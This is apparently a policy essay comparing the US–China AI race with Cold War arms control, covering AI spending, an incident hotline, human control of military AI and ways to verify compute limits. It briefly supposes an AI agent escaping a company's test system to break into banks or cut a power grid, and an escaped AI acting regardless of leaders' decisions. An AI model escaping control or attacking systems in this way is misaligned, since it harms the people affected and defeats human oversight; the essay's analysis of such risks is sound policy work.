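The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was the best-known attempt to exploit Soviet weakness, at least according to its admirers. Reagan announced it in March 1983 as a research programme to stop Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space, and critics soon called it Star Wars. Admirers argue that SDI threatened the Soviet Union with a contest in advanced technology that it could not afford, so Soviet leaders made concessions and eventually accepted defeat. The programme's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, always felt that SDI played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

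Soviet leaders cared about SDI. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the programme. This shows that SDI had value as a bargaining chip, but Reagan didn't trade it, so at Reykjavik it was an obstacle to obtaining Soviet cuts.

The Kataev papers, which revealed how inaccurate Soviet missiles were in the 1970s, also record the Soviet response to SDI. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig finds that SDI at first encouraged the Soviet arms industry, which won approval in July 1985 for two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons. These were mostly old projects under new names. Many never got beyond paper, and the most expensive had begun before SDI, so Podvig concludes that the response added little to the burden on the economy.

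One of these projects was a spacecraft called Skif, designed to carry a laser that could attack satellites. The Soviet Union rushed to launch a test version in May 1987, but its leaders were worried about the effect on arms talks and had cancelled most of the experiments on board. A software error stopped the spacecraft from reaching orbit. All work on the next Skif had ended by September.

Meanwhile Soviet engineers had found cheaper ways to counter SDI. A missile could burn its fuel faster, which would leave less time to shoot it down, or spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. It could release decoys, or split into several parts much earlier in its flight. The Soviet Union could also attack the American satellites. A commission of Soviet scientists and officials had already judged that prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig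 argues that the plans for countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI, which opened the way to the INF Treaty.

If he is right, the Soviet Union made that concession because it no longer feared the American programme. The timing supports him, since the Soviet government did not seriously discuss moving money from military to civilian spending until about 1988, after it had made its main decisions about SDI. His evidence is weaker on what Gorbachev privately feared, because Kataev worked on the defence industry and his papers mostly concern weapons and negotiations. A general worry about falling behind in technology could have influenced Gorbachev without appearing in those papers.

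Defence against nuclear missiles was also a poor way to exhaust a rival, because attacking was cheaper than defending. American studies in the 1960s, which Noren cites, found that the United States would have to spend three dollars for every extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on its attack to protect 70% of American industry, and one dollar to protect 40%. A country that tries to exhaust its rival by making a race expensive may therefore spend more than the rival does.

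### What the AI race costs

Most of the money for AI comes from a few American companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital spending of the four largest, meaning what they invest in long-lasting things such as data centres and chips. Their forecasts for 2026 rose during the year:

| | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
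| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total is nearly three times what the same companies spent two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*), which is growth of about 70% a year. Some of the total pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, it is a little over 2% of American output and, after adjusting for inflation, more than three times the average annual cost of American nuclear weapons estimated in *Atomic Audit*.

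Chinese spending is much smaller and harder to measure. In June 2025 Bank of America forecast that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion) in AI that year, with more than half coming from the government. The total would be about 0.5% of Chinese output. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of Amazon's forecast for 2026. These figures cover different years and include different kinds of spending, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

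In AI, the burden therefore falls far more heavily on the country that is ahead, whereas in the Cold War the Soviet Union, which was behind, gave up a much larger share of its output than the United States did.

American companies are starting to feel the cost of AI. By August 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon were both spending more than their businesses brought in, according to JRJ, a Chinese financial news site. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by the end of October this was true of the five largest technology companies combined. They can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing. *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (Gibson, 2026) cites a warning from the research firm GlobalData that the returns remain uncertain.

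### Why AI spending may not tire a country out

Missiles earn no revenue, so each one makes the next harder to afford, whereas AI can pay for its own expansion. In July 2026 the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power, were growing strongly. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found the same combination of strong demand and huge spending three months later. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet demand. If he is right, the companies can use the revenue from new capacity to build more, and cost no longer restrains them.

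Jassy has an interest in saying so. Some of the revenue may come from AI developers that pay their cloud bills with investors' money, and if so, it depends on the same optimism as the data centres. But unlike the Soviet defence ministry, AI companies have customers, and they will keep expanding for as long as those customers pay.

Followers can also copy AI cheaply. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed an American design that spies had supplied, but the Soviet Union still had to build every silo and warhead. With AI, most of the expense lies in finding out what works and training the model, and a follower can skip much of the research and some of the training. By Abiri's figures, matching GPT-3 cost about a tenth as much two years later. At that rate, a country content to stay two years behind could keep going for a very long time while spending a tenth as much as the leader.

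The saving is smaller for a country that wants to use AI widely as well as build it, because serving millions of users takes a lot of compute however the model was made. A follower also pays more if the leader guards its secrets better. Neither makes it easy to exhaust China, because a Chinese company can respond to a higher American budget by copying more and accepting a longer lag, much as the Soviet Union responded to SDI with decoys.

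The third difference favours restraint, because private investors can withdraw their money, while Soviet citizens had no such way to stop funding the missile programme. When Meta published its results in July 2026, its shares fell by 8%. An investment manager quoted by the Financial Times, whose report JRJ summarises, blamed this partly on Meta's lack of a clear plan to rent out its computing power. Meta has no cloud business, so investors found it harder to see how it would recoup its spending. They did not object to the spending of Amazon and Microsoft, whose shares rose.

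Investors therefore punish spending that doesn't look profitable, and they can do so within a day. They are much less likely to object to spending that is dangerous but profitable. The danger of losing control of AI would affect share prices only if investors expected to bear the losses.

### Who would tire first?

The United States looks more likely to slow down for lack of money, even though it is ahead. Its companies spend more than China's, pay for discoveries and depend on investors who can change their minds. China copies more and gets a larger share of its funding from the state, which has shown with its chip funds that it will pay for years without a quick return.

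If investors lost confidence, American spending would not stop immediately. JRJ reports that the four companies have promised to spend nearly $2.4 trillion in the coming years. Alphabet accounts for $902 billion and Meta for almost $700 billion, about half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun. Some of the leases run for 30 years. The totals include things unrelated to AI, such as film rights and consumer gadgets, and companies sometimes renegotiate or pay to escape a contract, but these commitments would still keep much of the building going.

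The equipment would also outlast the boom. When the telecommunications bubble burst in 2001, many companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and others bought the cable for a fraction of its cost. A slump in AI could leave the surviving laboratories with cheap compute. Progress might slow for a year or two and then recover quickly, although AI chips go out of date much faster than cable.

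An American slump would probably slow China too, because there would be less to copy. In the earlier example of a follower that closes 10% of the gap each month, halving the leader's pace would eventually halve the follower's. This would happen even if the follower kept up its spending, unless it could go faster on its own. Meanwhile the gap would shrink, so American officials would see China catching up just as American companies were cutting back.

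If a slump cut private investment, governments might replace the missing money. Replacing all of it would cost more than $700 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the US defence budget. Congress would be unlikely to pay for all of that, but it might well pay for the largest projects. A slump could therefore turn a mostly commercial competition into one between governments, which don't stop when a project loses money. The Soviet record suggests that governments can go on paying for decades.

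### Power and neighbours

Data-centre capacity and electricity can run short as well as money. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering data-centre capacity late. It did not mention investors. Electricity is a growing constraint. PJM, which runs the power grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. The price in its auctions rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $329 for the year starting in June 2026, partly because of data centres. Households pay some of this through their bills.

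On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes were about living next to a data centre and are weak evidence of how people see the race with China.

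Local opposition helped stop the missile defence of American cities in 1969, but interceptors had to be near the cities they protected, and Congress had to pay for them. A company that loses a vote in one county can build in another county or abroad. Forty-one local measures will raise the cost of building and delay some sites, but only state or national limits could cap the total.

These constraints also fall mainly on the United States. China is building power stations much faster, and its citizens don't vote on data centres. If power shortages and local votes slowed American companies, Chinese leaders would have no reason to see the delay as goodwill, and American supporters of racing would gain an argument for overriding the voters.

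### Gambling instead of giving up

A country that can't afford to keep up may look for a cheap way to change the outcome, even a very dangerous one, instead of bargaining. In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and building more would take years and a great deal of money. But it had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could hit American cities from Cuba. Historians disagree about how much Khrushchev sent missiles there to close the gap and how much to protect Cuba from invasion. To the extent that he wanted to close the gap, the shortage of money and long-range missiles helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

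Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is a starker case. The United States cut off Japan's oil that summer, when Japan had reserves for roughly two years. Japanese leaders knew that American industry could outproduce theirs many times over, but they concluded that waiting would only weaken Japan, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

China is not in that position. It has its own chipmakers, though they are weaker, and in 2026 it turned down American chips it could have bought. As long as its companies can stay within a year of the best models at a fraction of the cost, it has little reason to take desperate risks. That could change if American controls worked much better and superintelligence seemed close. A government that expected to lose permanently might then rush an unsafe system into use, sabotage American data centres or move against Taiwan.

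Companies in both countries can gamble too. A laboratory that is running out of money has less to lose from a bad release than one with a profitable business to protect, much like the weak teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. An investment slump would reduce the number of laboratories that could afford to compete, but for a time it would also leave several of them short of money and with less to lose.

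## Which nuclear restraints could work for AI

Most of the US–Soviet nuclear restraints that lasted suited both governments at the time, and each government could see whether the other was complying. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concluded that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it shows which methods would fail. Her method favours that conclusion, since she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and someone who thought the comparison worthless would be unlikely to write one.

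### How far the comparison goes

Several works Hatz reviewed contrast the shock of Hiroshima with today's disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Visible damage helps people agree that something is dangerous, but the destruction of Hiroshima did not prevent a nuclear race. Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme within weeks of the bombing.

Arms control also requires something to count, such as missile silos, which stay in place. AI models are harder to count because they are files that people can copy and send abroad. Many researchers therefore treat advanced chips as the AI equivalent of uranium, since few companies make them and training a leading model takes thousands of them. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that controls on chips may do little to stop a trained model from spreading once its developer releases it.

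The American and Soviet governments owned their warheads, so they could carry out a treaty by giving orders. An American president who signed an AI treaty would need legal power over the private companies that develop AI. China's government is closer to having that power, as its rules for AI developers show.

AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear missiles. Companies did not lose customers when missiles were destroyed, but a data centre that trains a military model may also serve hospitals and banks. According to one study in Hatz's review, the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missile, shows that inspectors must be able to tell banned systems from permitted ones. That is much harder with an AI model that can both repair and attack software.

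AI may also change too fast for treaties. START took nine years to negotiate. AI talks of the same length ending in 2026 would have begun in 2017, the year Google published the transformer and five years before ChatGPT was released.

A loss of control over AI could harm both countries, which favours restraint because it gives each government a stronger interest in its rival's safety than in the Cold War. But in one model that Hatz describes, spending more on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

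### A hotline for AI incidents

Of the nuclear restraints, the United States and China have come closest to copying the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical. The White House promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council promises it "in November 2026". The White House also calls the subject "SI", Trump's term, and said that both countries had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese statement says "AI".

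It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked the dialogue to the coming summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but five days later a photo caption in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. In the accompanying article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) wants the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a system.

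The two governments had already talked about AI at least once that autumn. China's commerce ministry said a first AI dialogue took place during the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to China's state broadcaster, CCTV.

Trade officials are a surprising choice for this job, because the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of an earlier AI dialogue, which met in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the Americans treated those talks as a way to manage risk, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the change makes practical sense because the trade teams meet often and have a stable channel.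 The analysis also says the talks are likely to lean towards export controls. Trade negotiators could offer access to chips in return for safety commitments, which might make a bargain easier, but a quarrel over tariffs could then hold up the safety work.

The larger gap is that nobody has defined an incident. Berkowitz notes that the kinds of event and warning are both unclear. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reports that time was short in September and that Chinese negotiators planned to take up specific problems in November. It suggests that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side stays silent.

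In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew which missiles they were arguing about, and needed a faster way to talk. An AI incident might begin without either government knowing. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test system and starts breaking into Chinese banks. The company has to notice, understand how serious it is and tell Washington, which then has to decide whether to tell Beijing. The new channel speeds up only the message to Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can test models and define thresholds.

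Washington might also hesitate to call, because it would be admitting that an American company had lost control of its AI and showing Beijing what that AI could do. Beijing would have to judge whether the warning was honest, since a government that had ordered the attack might also claim it was an accident. Technical details that helped Chinese engineers stop the agent would be more convincing than an apology.

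A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This is a good reason to practise, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) suggests in saying that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. If both channels work, they could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but like the original hotline, they would not limit what either country builds.

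### Promises to keep humans in command

The two governments have also promised to limit what AI may decide. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment, but it doesn't cover the AI systems that inform that decision. The commitment would still be met if a president had ten minutes to respond to an AI warning of incoming missiles and the warning was false.

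The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 may go much further, depending on which version of it is right. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would bar a drone from choosing a target alone, while the second would allow it as long as a person had launched the operation.

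China's account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military AI or an agreement about it. The three sets of promises differ in how much the two accounts overlap:

| | American account | Chinese account | What remains undefined |
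|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | How much AI may shape the warning and advice that leaders get |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | A dialogue on "SI" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on "AI" and a channel for incidents | What an incident is and how soon to report it |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed that humans must be involved | Xi called for AI to stay under human control | What "major" and "involved" mean, and whether China agrees that there was a deal |

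Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour is involved in every strike, but has 36 seconds to consider each. Foreign inspectors could not verify human control by examining a weapon, because its owner could switch between human approval and automatic fire by changing the software.

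Vagueness is a greater weakness than the lack of a treaty. In 1991, Bush and Gorbachev publicly promised to withdraw nuclear weapons. They didn't provide for inspections, but they named the kinds of weapons and said what would happen to them. The US and China could make a similar promise about AI, for example that no automated system will have the power to launch a nuclear weapon or to fire first at a crewed ship. It would still depend on trust, but generals on both sides would know what their leaders had promised.

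The Shenzhen understanding doesn't seem to have softened the wider competition. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that, at the same summit, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control. AsiaOne reports that Bessent thinks keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The new American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met.

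### What inspectors could count

A limit on building AI would require verification, and most proposals start with chips. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker studied nuclear inspections for lessons about AI and thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance.

Chip factories could record the serial number of every advanced chip, and owners could report where each one went. Inspectors would then check a random sample. If a country registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, checking 300 at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The method would not detect chips smuggled before the agreement or made in a secret factory, because they would not be registered.

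Large data centres are easier to find. Epoch AI relied partly on satellite images to estimate the Horinger site's power at up to 286 megawatts. By contrast, 750 H100 chips, roughly the threshold in the American rule on rented compute, need only about 1 megawatt and would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

Chips can also help show where they are. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip's owner may have delayed it on purpose.

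Such features are politically difficult. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied it had any. To Beijing, a chip that reports its location to an American company looks like a spying device, and one that can shut itself down looks like a weapon. An acceptable design would probably need parts that engineers from both countries could inspect, or monitoring equipment that they built together.

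Counting chips does not show what they are used for. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check this without companies handing their models to a rival. While a model is training, the developer regularly saves a copy and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, but it will no longer match if anyone alters the copy. Inspectors then choose a stretch of training at random, and a computer that both countries trust repeats it. If the result differs too much from the saved copy, the developer has lied about the training. The declared work must also add up to roughly what the chips could have done in that time, so that no large block of computing goes unexplained.

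*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to monitoring work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. If each approach had only a 50% chance of catching a large violation, and all six were truly independent, a violator would have less than a 2% chance of escaping them all. In practice, a government that can silence its engineers may also be able to tamper with its chips, so the real chance of escape would be higher.

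Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify compliance this way, but some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore have to rely at first on declarations, satellites and human inspectors. These would be adequate for counting the largest data centres but much less effective for checking what happened inside them.

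### What would escape inspection

An agreement that covers smaller projects needs more intrusive inspection. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 (released in 2023). The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be kept at a monitored site. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the training limit. But 16 chips fit in two servers, which satellites cannot find.

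A fixed compute limit also weakens over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer just under the limit could build a model that would originally have needed eight times as much compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods, which the draft treaty also tries to do. Monitoring research is much harder than counting chips, and it gives governments a reason to watch people who have done nothing wrong.

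Some dangerous work may be hard to distinguish from ordinary business. The chips used to answer customers' questions could also run AI agents that do research, and a company could distil a rival's model with far less compute than it took to train the original. Open-weight models cannot be recalled, because thousands of people already have copies. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into a military data centre, at least at first.

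The best candidates for verified limits are therefore the largest training runs and data centres, where a violation would be expensive and hard to hide. SALT I limited silos for the same reason, but the United States and the Soviet Union then added warheads to their missiles. A limit on training runs might similarly push companies towards better algorithms or towards running existing models for longer, both of which are harder to see.

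### Slowing down alone

A company or government can also slow down first and hope that others follow. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research greater capabilities.

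The delay probably did little to slow AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, and every other company kept working. But six more weeks of safety work on a particular model could still prevent a serious failure of that model, a benefit the estimate doesn't include.

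Unilateral steps may already have had some influence among American companies. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Altman scaled back OpenAI's development in September, the same month Amodei first called for a slowdown. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Amodei's call may not have prompted Altman's decision, since both men had seen the same warnings from safety researchers.

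Neither China nor any rival company is known to have taken a matching step in the five days after the November announcement, though that is very little time. China has weaker reasons to follow than the Soviet Union had in 1963. Kennedy could stop every American nuclear test in the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union could detect one if he broke his word. Amodei controls one company, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it starts training a model. He also wants Washington to deny China powerful chips, so Chinese officials may see his delay as a pause by an opponent rather than as an offer.

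A better test would be for the leading American companies to all delay training for three months and let an outside auditor confirm it. Beijing could then believe the delay and copy it. The companies might worry that competition law forbids such a deal, and their investors might object. The US government could remove both obstacles, but the Trump administration has shown no wish to do so.

### Could an accident do what Cuba did?

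Many people who doubt that governments will act in time hope that a frightening but survivable accident will persuade leaders to act. For example, an AI agent that shut down part of a power grid for a day might push the US and Chinese leaders towards an agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis pushed Kennedy and Khrushchev.

In the worked example of two racing countries, such a fright would have to raise both governments' estimates of the risk. Suppose each government thinks the gap between a safe defeat and a catastrophe is five times the gap between winning and a safe defeat. If both see a 5% chance that a hurried winner would cause a catastrophe, each does better to race whatever the other does. If an accident raised both estimates to 15%, each would do better to pause if the other paused too, but neither would stop alone. An agreement would then be possible, though the governments would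 still have to reach it. If only one of them raised its estimate, the other would keep racing.

Both governments would also have to draw the same lesson from an AI accident, which is less likely than it was after the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. In that crisis, each leader knew that the other could destroy his country. An AI accident might happen inside one company in one country. Chinese leaders could blame an American accident on careless American companies, while American leaders could decide that they needed better models to defend themselves. People might also argue for months over whether the AI had escaped control, somebody had misused it, or a foreign government had sabotaged it.

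Smaller incidents may come first and weaken the effect of a larger one. By late September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed a series of cases in which its AI behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. These added to public worry, but Trump still opposed slowing down. If the damage grows gradually, each event may seem only slightly worse than the last, and there may never be a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

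The US and China would also be unwise to count on a crisis that pushes them towards restraint without doing irreversible harm. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev could step back because the missiles would not be launched without their orders. An AI system that had escaped control would keep acting whatever leaders decided, and the first incident serious enough to demand a response might already be irreversible. Even a recoverable incident could speed up the race, as the Soviet Union's humiliation in Cuba may have encouraged its missile build-up.

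Governments could prepare so that a smaller shock would be enough to prompt restraint. Yuyuan Tantian argues that unless incidents must be reported, nobody can collect the cases needed to see how the risks are changing. The nuclear power and aviation industries learn from near misses in this way, and one study in Hatz's review recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report. A shared record of near misses might bring the US and Chinese governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

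### The case against a deal

Sceptics object that an agreement would help the country that is behind. If it held the United States at its present level and let China catch up, a nine-month American lead would disappear in about nine months, or sooner if Chinese companies copied more. The talks could also help China, since a good method for testing a model may show how to improve it. Trump made much the same argument in September.

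An agreement to freeze AI at its current level in both countries would preserve the United States' lead, so China would have little reason to sign it. Hatz reports a similar explanation for the failure of the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control: the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz concludes that a proposal that locks in one country's advantage will not look fair to its rival.

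SALT I let the Soviet Union have more missile launchers while the United States kept its lead in bombers and warheads. In a similar trade under an AI agreement, Washington could allow China more chips for everyday use in return for inspected limits on large training runs. China would have no reason to comply with a treaty that offered it nothing, though American critics would object that the trade rewards the country that is behind.

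The second objection is that nobody could enforce the rules. Many of the works in Hatz's review discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and several point out that the agency has struggled to make countries obey. No court could punish China or the United States. In practice, the only penalty for cheating would be that the other country stopped complying too.

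That was also true of the American–Soviet treaties, and it was often enough. Small-scale cheating gained little, because a hundred extra warheads would not have let either country disarm the other. Whether the same threat would work for AI depends on how much a country could gain by cheating before its rival found out. A hidden cluster with 5% of a permitted cluster's compute would take 20 times as long to train the same model, or five years for a run that normally takes three months. Inspectors would probably have time to find it. But if a small team with a better method could reach superintelligence in a few months, it would be too late to catch them afterwards.

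The third objection is that neither government wants a broad agreement now. Sarah Kreps, who favours a fast and open race, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". According to a study in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. Governments with no shared idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like have less basis for an agreement.

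These objections apply much more strongly to a pause or a cap than to narrower agreements. The United States would lose none of its lead by defining an AI incident, reporting one promptly or promising that no machine will launch a nuclear weapon. Both countries could also forbid the release of models that help people make biological weapons, since neither gains if terrorists get such weapons. They would still have to agree on how to test models for this ability, and Chinese companies that release open-weight models would have more to give up. But others could often detect a violation, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model.
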